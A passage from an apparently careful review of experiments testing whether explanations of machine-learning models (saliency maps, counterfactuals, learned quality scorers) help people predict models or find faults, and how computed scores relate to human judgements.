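No method helped with the foxes. This agrees with an earlier experiment in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020). Participants learned from the maps about some image features the network responded to, but the maps helped them only a little in predicting its output for new images.

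Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed because they show which parts of an image influence a model but not which features of those parts matter. A map may highlight the ears of both foxes without showing whether the model relies on their size, shape or colour. To test this idea, they measured how similar the highlighted patches from the two classes looked. The scores for the foxes ranged from 0.378 to 0.410, higher than most scores for the other two scenarios. But integrated gradients scored 0.411 on the leaves and still helped people significantly, so similarity cannot be the whole explanation.

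They also checked whether computed faithfulness predicted usefulness and found that it did not. Deletion scores had a weak and possibly negative relation to Utility, and some of the least useful methods for the huskies and leaves had some of the best deletion scores. Insertion scores and a version of faithfulness correlation predicted Utility no better. But each scenario included only six methods, and with six points a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The results rule out a dependable link between these scores and usefulness, but a moderate link could easily have gone undetected.

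This kind of experiment is affordable. Testing one explanation method in one scenario cost about $50 with lay people on Mechanical Turk, though loan officers would charge more.

### When people can see the answer for themselves

In other experiments with saliency maps, people could often do the task just by looking at the picture, so it is harder to tell what the maps contributed.

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, asked 62 people whether partly hidden faces were angry or happy. People saw only the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest, starting with 5% of the picture and rising to 60%. The computed score was the model's accuracy on the same masked pictures. People did best with guided backpropagation and worst with the plain gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides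 it among the neurons at each layer, was in between. The methods had no consistent ranking by the model's accuracy, which was sometimes highest with the plain gradient.

The participants named the emotion rather than the model's output, so this was not forward simulation. Guided backpropagation tends to trace outlines, and the outline of a smile is easy to recognise. The model was also inaccurate. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), a longer version of the study, reports results that work out at 59% accuracy on the angry and happy faces, while always answering "happy" would have been right 61% of the time. A score based on this model's predictions was very unlikely to rank anything reliably, so the mismatch with people's performance is weak evidence about computed scores for a model that works.

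In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to judge whether a classifier had labelled a photograph correctly. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw three similar training photographs with the same label.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, a rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence was right 81% of the time. People who saw only the confidence were right 85% of the time, and people with heatmaps up to 89%. But one of the heatmaps came from a separate program that finds the main object in a photograph without using the classifier, and it helped about as much as GradCAM. When the researchers included harder photographs and some altered to fool the classifier, people averaged 72.1% with this unrelated heatmap and 72.6% with GradCAM. The heatmaps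 may have helped people find the object without giving them any information about the model.

Lay people know less about dog breeds than about everyday objects. On ordinary photographs of dogs, people with heatmaps did worse than the simple confidence rule, while people who saw three training photographs did slightly better than the rule (82.9% to 81.1%). Training photographs were also the most helpful explanation for ImageNet, including in a small test with eleven machine learning researchers. A review of saliency map experiments, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), similarly finds that other types of explanation usually did better than saliency maps.

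Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether people judged a label more accurately when the heatmap overlapped well with a box drawn around the object. For GradCAM on ImageNet, accuracy had correlations of 0.15 to 0.22 with three overlap scores, so each score accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in accuracy. In all other cases, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

This result is weaker evidence against computed scores than it seems. Overlap with a box measures plausibility, so the result does not apply to faithfulness scores such as deletion. The analysis also used only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, for which the right answer was always "yes", so it could not show whether a heatmap helped people catch the classifier's mistakes.

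In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to forward simulation. For each of twelve ImageNet classes, 166 graduates in information and communication technology saw three photographs, each with saliency maps. They estimated the classifier's accuracy on that class, then predicted which of six more photographs it would classify correctly.

| | GradCAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
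| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of the map inside the object's box (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Guided backpropagation was best on four of the seven computed scores, but GradCAM helped people most. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the maps or how satisfied they were with them.

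GradCAM's advantage was small and may have come partly from the display. The GradCAM maps were laid over a clearly visible photograph, while the guided backpropagation maps had no photograph behind them, although everyone could see the originals just above. People did somewhat better than guessing, which would give 50% wrong predictions, but the experiment had no group without maps, so they might have done equally well from the photographs alone.

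Kares and colleagues also tested whether each computed score predicted the errors in people's accuracy estimates. Of the 21 combinations of score and method, 12 gave a significant result, but in 7 of those, better scores accompanied larger errors. For GradCAM and LIME, for example, people made better estimates when the maps were less stable. Deletion and overlap with the object's bounding box were the only scores for which this never happened.

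These associations are less certain than the significance tests suggest, because everyone in a group saw the same twelve classes and the analysis allowed for differences between people but not between classes. If people happened to guess well for two or three classes with unstable maps, instability would appear to help them guess.

### Setting correctness in advance

The methods in these experiments differ in both how their maps look and how faithful they are. Baer and colleagues separated these factors by constructing the explanations themselves. They generated wavy lines of 200 points and added to each either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) spanning 15% of its length. The rest of the line had random ups and downs of similar size, which made the added feature hard to spot.

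A heatmap then highlighted part of the line. In the fully correct version, it covered the peak or valley. To make it less correct, the researchers moved the highlight sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the feature, without changing its size or general appearance. The supposed AI always followed the rule and was not a real model, so the researchers knew the correct explanation exactly.

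Each of 200 people saw heatmaps at one level of correctness. They predicted the class of 20 lines and learned after each one what the AI had decided, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. The heatmaps stayed visible during the test, but they could not give away the answer because they showed only where the feature was and not whether it was a peak or a valley. (Baer and colleagues describe the experiment by Colin's group as working the same way, but that group hid the explanations during the test.)

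| Correctness | Participants | Average accuracy in the test | Participants who named the right rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

Lowering the explanations' correctness from 100% to 70% or 55% significantly reduced the accuracy of people's predictions. Guessing would give an accuracy of .5.

The result for 85% is inconclusive. Before collecting data, the researchers decided that a loss of .10, or two more mistakes in 20, would be large enough to matter. The estimated loss at 85% was .066, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of .148 to a gain of .017. A small error in the explanation may therefore make no difference, or it may lead people to get about three more answers in 20 wrong.

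Baer and colleagues interpret the results as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, because people's accuracy hardly fell between 70% and 55%. But at 70% people were already only .044 above guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. It fell by .066 in the first step, .081 in the second and .019 in the third, and a steady decline would also level off like this near chance. The small last drop is therefore not evidence that people can tolerate small errors.

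With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test lines right, while many of the others did little better than guessing, a split that the averages don't show. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct explanations seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how the model behaved, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly.

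Many people failed even with perfect explanations. The heatmap showed them where to look, but they still had to notice that the shape of the line there decided the class. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the highlighting, not the line underneath. They may not have understood what the heatmap was for.

Some people predicted well but did not name the right rule. Of the 23 who did best with fully correct explanations, 12 named the rule, 9 named something else and 2 reported no pattern. Shapes in a wavy line are hard to describe, so some of the 11 who did not name the rule may have known more than they could put into words. Others may have learned to match shapes to classes without realising it. In a bank, an officer who could predict refusals but was wrong about the reason might give applicants useless advice.

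People also judged their own understanding poorly. At 70% correctness, 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group performed barely better than chance.

### Small differences in score and large losses of correctness

Colin's group found that faithfulness scores did not predict how well people would do, while Baer and colleagues found that correctness had a clear effect. These findings are compatible because the correlational studies compared a few methods that differed in sharpness, complexity and layout, but often only slightly in their computed scores. In the experiment by Kares and colleagues, GradCAM and LIME had almost identical deletion scores, 0.127 and 0.128, yet people's estimates of the classifier's accuracy were about three percentage points closer with GradCAM. Something that deletion does not measure must have made the difference, such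 as the shape of the highlighted regions or the photograph behind them. Guided backpropagation had a much better deletion score, but this did not make up for GradCAM's other advantages.

Baer and colleagues varied only the correctness of the explanation, and by a large amount. They also knew how correct each explanation was, whereas a deletion score only estimates this. Their participants could not rely on prior knowledge, unlike someone looking at a photograph of a husky. A loan officer is probably in between, since they know what income and debt mean but cannot tell from the form who will repay.

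A developer could therefore reasonably use computed scores to reject badly wrong explanations, if the scores detect the fault. Choosing between two methods with similar scores requires a test with people. These experiments do not show where to set the cutoff for rejection, because the 85% result was inconclusive and nobody knows where current methods would fall on Baer's scale. Baer's experiment also had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether an explanation that is 70% correct is worse than none.

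### Predicting a model and deciding with its help

A loan officer needs to make good decisions about loans, and predicting the model is at best a step towards that. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two tasks using photographs of meals. In one experiment, people predicted whether a simulated AI would classify a meal's fat content as above a given percentage. In another, people made that judgement themselves while seeing the AI's recommendation. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

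People who predicted the AI trusted and preferred the example photographs, while people who made their own decisions trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, even though they were better at spotting the AI's mistakes with the photographs. A designer who asked the decision-makers which explanation they liked would have chosen the less helpful one. This is good evidence that preferences are a poor guide to which explanation helps. It is weaker evidence against forward simulation, because a reversal in preferences does not show that accuracy in predicting the AI fails to carry over to decisions.

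Buçinca and colleagues object more generally that a prediction task forces people to study the explanations. Someone making a real decision can ignore them, and often will, because reading them takes effort. A loan officer with forty applications to get through may look only at the model's score, and then an explanation that did very well in forward simulation would make no difference.

People can also predict a model's outputs without knowing when those outputs are wrong. A loan officer who could predict every output of the credit model, and who trusted them all, would approve the same bad loans as the model. In the husky example, people who learned that the model relied on snow could also see that the animal was not a wolf, so they knew when to overrule the model. A loan officer cannot tell from an application whether the applicant will repay.

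The mix of cases also differs between experiments and work. Colin and colleagues made the model wrong half the time so that prior knowledge would not help. In deployment its mistakes would be much rarer, and an officer would have to stay alert through long runs of correct outputs to catch one. Forward simulation also counts every mismatch equally, while a bank may lose far more from a loan that defaults than from turning away a good applicant.

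## Experiments comparing computed scores with people's ratings

Asking people to rate explanations is easier than testing whether they can predict a model's behavior, which requires training rounds, test cases and control groups. Researchers can then check whether highly rated explanations also have good computed scores.

### Seven scores for 85 counterfactuals

Liedeker and colleagues compared computed scores with people's ratings of counterfactual explanations. They used three public datasets for classifying mushrooms as edible or poisonous, people into seven weight categories, and patients by whether they have heart disease. They trained an XGBoost model on each dataset and selected 85 counterfactuals: 30 for mushrooms, 30 for obesity and 25 for heart disease.

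The researchers recruited 167 people through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. Each person rated twelve counterfactuals, four from each dataset. A table showed the original case beside the changed one and highlighted the differences. Participants judged whether the model's predicted class was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, on a four-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". About 24 people rated each counterfactual. The answers to the five questions mostly rose and fell together, so the researchers averaged them into an overall rating.

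They then compared the ratings with seven computed scores: sparsity, proximity, closeness to the training data, diversity, the oracle score, the trust score and completeness. Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the overall rating (r = 0.307). The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

With a correlation of 0.307, the trust score accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. Someone using the score to choose between two counterfactuals would pick the better-rated one roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

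The results for individual datasets were very different from each other.

| Dataset | Scores that correlated with several ratings | Size of the correlations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mushrooms | sparsity, proximity, closeness, diversity | −0.38 to −0.64 |
| Obesity | diversity, trust score, completeness | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | none | not significant |

Diversity had negative correlations for mushrooms and positive ones for obesity. Opposite correlations can cancel out when researchers pool the data, so a score with a pooled correlation near zero may still be related to the ratings in some datasets. But a developer working with new data would not know which direction to expect. Some of these correlations may also be due to chance. Seven scores, six ratings and three datasets give 126 correlations, and about six would be significant at the 5% level even if none were real.

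Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity, but these preferences may be the other way round. On the printed scale, 1 is the most favourable answer and 4 the least, and they do not mention reversing it. If they used the raw numbers, a higher trust score corresponds to worse ratings. Either way, the relationship changes sign between the datasets.

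### Why combining scores did not help

Researchers often report several scores together, which only makes sense if the combination is more informative than any one of them. Liedeker and colleagues tested all 127 combinations of their seven scores with five kinds of statistical model. They used cross-validation, which means that they split the explanations into five groups, fitted a model to four of them, predicted the ratings in the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every group. They measured success with

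R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is an explanation's actual rating, ŷ is the predicted rating and ȳ is the average rating. The second sum is the error from guessing the average every time. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and guessing the average gives 0. A negative R² means that the predictions had larger squared errors than the average would have had.

For example, suppose three counterfactuals have ratings of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4, and a model predicts 2.3, 2.2 and 2.1. Its squared errors add up to 0.18. Guessing 2.2 for all three would give only 0.08, so R² is 1 − 0.18/0.08 = −1.25.

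Linear regression did about this badly on average, with an R² of −1.253. Random forests did best, with −0.474. Extra information can make predictions worse because a regression on seven scores has to estimate eight numbers from only 20 to 24 explanations. It partly fits chance patterns in that small sample, which makes its predictions for the remaining explanations less accurate.

The exact size of a negative R² is hard to interpret. The researchers may have averaged R² over the five groups, as common software does by default. If so, always guessing the average of the explanations used for fitting would give around −0.4 for groups of six and −0.6 for groups of five, because a few held-out explanations usually have a somewhat different average from the rest. The random forests would then have done about as well as this constant guess, rather than worse.

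The paper illustrates its results with predictions of how satisfying people found the heart disease counterfactuals. Random forests had a positive R² for 95 of the 127 combinations of scores. The best combination used three scores and reached an R² of 0.33, and the best results declined as the researchers added more scores. The 0.33 is probably an overestimate, because it is the highest of 127 results from just 25 explanations.

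### What a study of this size could miss

The study could reliably detect only large effects. With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.50, or a combination of seven scores with an R² of 0.40. Liedeker and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 42 counterfactuals per dataset to detect an R² of 0.30, and about 89 to detect 0.15. More raters would not have solved this, because each counterfactual adds only one data point to the correlation however many people rate it.

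People often disagreed about the same counterfactual, though, and more raters would have made each average rating more precise. Noise in the ratings weakens every correlation. If half of the variation in the average ratings were noise, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.35.

The counterfactuals were also rather alike. A single method produced them all, they all reached the desired class, and their overall ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.22 on the four-point scale. The study therefore doesn't show whether the scores could identify much worse counterfactuals.

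Liedeker and colleagues argue that a score good enough to replace human judgement would have shown a large effect. Their argument is convincing for choosing between individual counterfactuals, because even with a correlation of 0.5, the one with the better score would have the worse rating about a third of the time. It is less convincing for comparing two methods over thousands of cases, where averaging removes much of the noise.

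### Overlap with human answers

Researchers often score text explanations by their overlap with an explanation that a person has written or selected. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, tested this practice on HotpotQA, a public benchmark for systems that answer questions. A system receives parts of ten Wikipedia articles, answers a question and selects the sentences that support its answer. The benchmark compares these sentences with the ones that human annotators chose, using the F1 score:

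F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the system's sentences that the annotators also chose, and recall is the share of the annotators' sentences that the system found.

One question is about the area of the desert around Ghanzi, a town in Botswana. The annotators chose one sentence that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari Desert and another that gives the desert's area as 900,000 km². A system that selects either of these sentences and one irrelevant sentence has an F1 of 0.5, but readers can see where the number came from only if the system selects the sentence that gives the area.

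Schuff and colleagues asked 75 crowdworkers to rate ten real systems and five artificial ones, including one that gave correct answers with random supporting sentences. Five people rated each system, judging 25 questions each. They rated whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct, and whether it helped them understand how the system had reached it. Most correlations between the computed scores and the ratings were below 0.5. The benchmark ranks systems by joint F1, which combines the scores for the answer and the supporting sentences. Joint F1 correlated moderately with whether people felt they understood how the system had reached its answer.

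A factor analysis, which groups measures that vary together, gave a clearer result. Scores for answer accuracy grouped with people's judgements of whether the answers were correct, but Joint F1, the score used for ranking, did not group with any of the human ratings. So a computed score can match people's judgements when both measure the same thing, but Joint F1 did not match their judgements of explanations.

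Earlier studies that Schuff and colleagues cite found similarly weak correlations between computed scores and people's ratings of written explanations. In one study, the best of ten scores correlated with the ratings at 0.29. In another, the best of eleven correlated at 0.39. People's ratings of clarity and informativeness there correlated with each other at 0.82, so the ratings were not pure noise, although people may have carried over a general impression from one question to the next.

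Schuff and colleagues also compared systems submitted within the same twelve months. The correlations between joint F1 and people's ratings fell from moderately positive for early submissions to low or negative for later ones. They attribute this decline to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. This is plausible, since developers were competing for the highest joint F1. But each twelve-month period included only a few of the ten real systems, and the later systems may have been too similar for people to tell apart.

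### Liking an explanation and being helped by it

A weak correlation with people's ratings counts against a score only if the ratings are a good standard, and people may like explanations that do not help them. Liedeker's participants judged explanations about mushrooms without having to decide whether to eat one, so they could not find out whether an explanation was useful. One of the five questions was about whether the model's prediction was accurate, so the overall rating partly measures agreement with the model. A score unrelated to these ratings could still predict which explanations lead to better decisions.

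Several experiments suggest that the explanations people approve of are not always the ones that help them. In the study of meals by Buçinca's group, people who made their own decisions preferred the explanations that helped them less. Schuff and colleagues cite a follow-up that found a trade-off between how highly people rated a system and how well they performed with it. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports no significant difference in satisfaction between people who received actionable explanations and people who received placebo ones, which look like explanations but contain nothing useful. This evidence is weaker because the experiment also failed to show that people were more satisfied with placebo explanations than with none, so its measure of satisfaction may not have been very sensitive.

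People's confidence can be just as misleading. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people tried to work out an AI agent's goal from explanations of its behaviour. More confident people were more often right with one kind of explanation but more often wrong with another. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings matched their ability to predict the AI only when the explanations were fully correct. Ratings may therefore be least reliable for faulty explanations, which developers most need to find.

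In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the gap between explanations' quality scores and their usefulness directly, but with language models as the readers. They trained a model to forecast a French household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then turned the SHAP attributions for 60 weeks into short texts. In an earlier study, texts of this kind had received automated quality scores of 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also made all 2,730 judgements about whether the texts were useful.

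In one experiment, readers estimated the size of a forecast's error by choosing one of four ranges. The control text was a real explanation of a different week's forecast.

| What the reader saw | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data, SHAP values and the model's past accuracy | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| The same, plus the text for this week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| The same, plus a text for another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

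Neither text significantly changed accuracy. Confidence rose significantly with the correct text, while the increase with the wrong text fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having a text raised confidence, whatever the text contained. The data fit this explanation, but both increases were less than 0.15 on a five-point scale.

The accuracy figures are even less informative, because the readers were bad at the task. The true error was in the second range for 29 of the 60 weeks, so always choosing that range would have been right 48.3% of the time, more often than the readers were with or without a text. Another experiment in the study used the same task, information and texts, but readers given the correct text were right 39.2% of the time, compared with 47.9% in this one. That gap is larger than any difference in accuracy in the table.

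A test with corrupted data gave stronger evidence of harm. The researchers changed the household's past consumption to be too low for winter or too high for summer, which made the forecasts unreliable. The readers identified 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without a text, but only 15% with one. The texts explained the corrupted figures as if they were normal. A fluent explanation might similarly reassure a loan officer about an application with a corrupted income field. Lukassen and colleagues think people may be even more susceptible than language models, but they did not test this.

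Whether people like an explanation still matters for some purposes. Schuff and colleagues point out that people will not use an explanation they dislike, even if it would have helped them.

### Learning a score from human judgements

Developers who want to predict whether people will approve of an explanation can train a model on examples of people's ratings. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) built such a model, called PASTA, for explanations of image classifiers. They had 24 people rate explanations from 20 methods, asking questions such as whether the explanation was easy to understand and whether it matched how they would explain the predicted class themselves. They then trained a neural network to predict the ratings from the explanation and the class label. For a saliency map, the network receives the photograph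 with the heatmap laid over it.

PASTA never runs the classifier, so it cannot check whether the heatmap is faithful. Kazmierczak and colleagues therefore suggest using it with a faithfulness score.

Asking an existing language model for ratings is cheaper. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from GPT-5.4 with those of 48 people and found a correlation of 0.693, but from only four explanations, each rated on eight qualities. If the model and the people agree that explanations are generally clear but hard to act on, the correlation will be high even if they disagree about which explanation is best. For how well the explanations supported action, the model's ranking was almost the reverse of the people's (−0.894), though four explanations are too few for a reliable result.

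GPT-5.4 also rated how faithful SHAP and LIME explanations were. Its ratings correlated at 0.749 with one measure of stability, but at −0.127 with a deletion-style score. GPT-5.4 could not test the explained model, but its instructions named the explanation method, so its ratings may partly reflect the reputation of SHAP, which was also the more stable method.

Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reject Low-Quality Explanations via User Feedback*, trained a scorer for feature attributions. Their system withholds a prediction when the score of its explanation is too low, and leaves the decision to a person. They trained the scorer as follows:

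1. People rate each explanation and mark any features whose credit seems wrong.
2. The researchers label an explanation as good if its average rating is at least 3 out of 5, and otherwise as poor.
3. A program creates extra examples by slightly changing some credits. In a good explanation, it changes only the credits that people marked as wrong. In a poor one, it changes only those they accepted. In both cases, it assumes that the label stays the same.
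4. A simple classifier learns to distinguish good explanations from poor ones.

The first test of the method used eight datasets and no human raters. A random forest served as the expert, and an explanation counted as poor if it differed too much from the random forest's explanation. AUC measured how well each scorer ranked good explanations above poor ones. The learned scorer's average AUC was about 0.24 higher than a computed faithfulness score's. On credit card data, its AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.42 for faithfulness and 0.53 for complexity.

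This comparison favoured the learned scorer because a faithful explanation of a model that works differently from the random forest would count as poor. A faithfulness score therefore could not be expected to do well, so the result does not show that the learned scorer is better at finding useful explanations.

For the test with people, the researchers used a model that estimates the chance of a football shot becoming a goal, and 175 football fans rated explanations for 1,050 shots. After the researchers excluded careless raters and explanations that divided opinion, 718 explanations remained. The learned scorer's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.51 for a version of PASTA adapted to this kind of data and 0.5 for guessing. The learned scorer was therefore only modestly useful, even with the most disputed cases removed. The researchers did not compare it with faithfulness or stability scores on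 these ratings.

The scorer worked best in the simulated tests when it was given only the explanation. Adding the details of the case reduced its average AUC by about 0.16, probably because there were too few examples to learn how explanations should vary between cases. It may therefore have learned which patterns of credits usually look odd, rather than whether a pattern suits the case.

The football fans rated whether an explanation matched how they would explain the prediction themselves, so the scorer learned to estimate how plausible an explanation seems to people. A filter based on these scores might hide the odd explanations that reveal faults. Stradiotti and colleagues also expect the remaining predictions to be only marginally more accurate.

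The same procedure could use other labels, such as whether a loan officer made the right decision after reading the explanation. These labels would cost more to collect, and each would be less informative, because an officer can be right by luck or wrong despite a good explanation.

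## Experiments in which people use explanations to find faults

People can approve of an explanation, or learn to predict a model from it, without noticing that the model relies on the wrong thing. Other experiments test directly whether explanations reveal such faults.

### Spurious correlations

In a spurious correlation, a feature predicts the right answer in a dataset but has no meaningful connection to it. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) gives an example from chest X-rays. Networks trained to detect pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital system an image came from, because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than others. If 40% of one hospital's X-rays show pneumonia and only 5% of another's do, a model can predict the disease fairly well at those two hospitals without using any information about the lungs, but it would be useless at a third.

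Researchers call this a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data. This is why held-out accuracy did not expose the text classifier that relied on "Posting".

### Planting a false cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut that the reader does not already suspect. They trained networks to sort hand X-rays by the patient's stage of growth, knee X-rays by the severity of arthritis, and photographs of dogs by breed. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty.

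To confirm that a model had learned the cue, the researchers added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the model switched to the class linked to the cue. Faulty models switched more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for sound models, which were trained without the cue.

They tried three kinds of explanation:

- Feature attributions, from plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.
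- Concept activation, which measures how much a class depends on a concept chosen by the user. The user supplies images that show the concept, such as X-rays with hospital tags, and the method finds what distinguishes them inside the network.
- Training point ranking, which estimates which training images had the most influence on a prediction.

For attributions, the computer test measured structural similarity. The researchers treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for hand X-rays.

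| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty model's map and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model's map and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound models' maps, for images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Faulty model's map and a map of the blurred area alone | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

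The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. For dogs, the plain gradient's map matched the tag slightly better for the fault-free model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore only weak evidence of a fault. None of the methods reliably located the blur.

The third row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps of ordinary images would not warn anyone about the tag. Three of the four methods gave only weakly similar maps for the two models, but maps from two sound models trained from different starting points might differ just as much. An engineer with a single model would also have nothing to compare its maps with.

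Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those specific concepts, and it gave fewer false alarms than attributions did. When the researchers tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they could not distinguish the faulty model from the sound one.

### Telling people what to look for

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for deployment. They warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and did not warn the others. The table gives the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

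| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept activation rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, all three explanations lowered its rating from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. SmoothGrad and concept activation did not also lower the sound model's rating, so they may have helped a little. But a rating of 3 would not stop a release, and differences of one point may not mean much here. People who had a warning but no explanation rated the faulty model higher than the sound one.

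Willingness to deploy a model is also an indirect measure of whether people have found its fault. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports pilot studies in which participants judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

Knowing the cue matters because the user has to choose what to examine with each kind of explanation. An attribution can expose a hospital tag only if the engineer explains the score for the class linked to the tag, on an image that has one. Concept activation requires a collection of tagged images. With training point ranking, the engineer has to start from a tagged image and then notice that the most influential training images also have tags.

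But an engineer who already suspects the tag can test the model directly by pasting the tag onto other X-rays, as the researchers did. For findings that are harder to paste, *RoentMod* (2025) generates modified chest X-rays. Its developers used these to show that advanced diagnostic models may rely on shortcuts. Explanations would be most valuable for finding cues nobody has thought of, which are the cues they missed in this experiment.

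### A classifier in place of the reader

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about unknown cues than these results suggest. They also found another problem with structural similarity. In an artificial example, a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965, almost as high as the 1.000 for an ideal heatmap of the planted cue.

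Their own test replaces the human reader with a classifier:

1. For each cue, train 100 faulty models and 100 sound ones.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind, and label each explanation "faulty" or "sound".
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the explanation alone.
4. Measure its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models.

The models classified simple shapes. The table shows the range across the three cues: a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Unrelated images" do not contain the cue and belong to a class that the researchers had not linked to it.

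| Explanation | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, unrelated images | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, unrelated images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72–0.83 | 0.59–0.69 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.71–0.86 | 0.68–0.87 | 0.62–0.84 |
| Concept extraction | 0.71–0.74 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.57–0.72 | 0.56–0.64 |

The near-perfect results for 3D shapes are surprising. If a heatmap only highlighted what the model was using, faulty and sound models would have the same heatmap for an unrelated image, since both would be using the shape. The classifier must have detected some other trace of the fault. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of it in the heatmaps and conclude that the information is often invisible to people.

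The two papers reach opposite conclusions partly because they use "unknown" differently. The classifier was given no description of the cue, but it was trained on the explanations of 70 models with the same fault. An engineer with one suspicious model has no such collection, and could build one only by choosing a cue to plant. Because each classifier was tested on the cue it had been trained to detect, the test shows that explanations contain traces of a fault, but not that anyone could recognise a new kind of fault from them.

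### Clinicians and a biased model

Adebayo's participants knew that their job was to judge the model, but in ordinary use, people read explanations while trying to do something else. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues studied this situation in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause of each patient's acute respiratory failure. The clinicians based their diagnoses on the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray.

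Each clinician diagnosed two patients alone, then six with a model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density (a sign of age), instead of the lungs.

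| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
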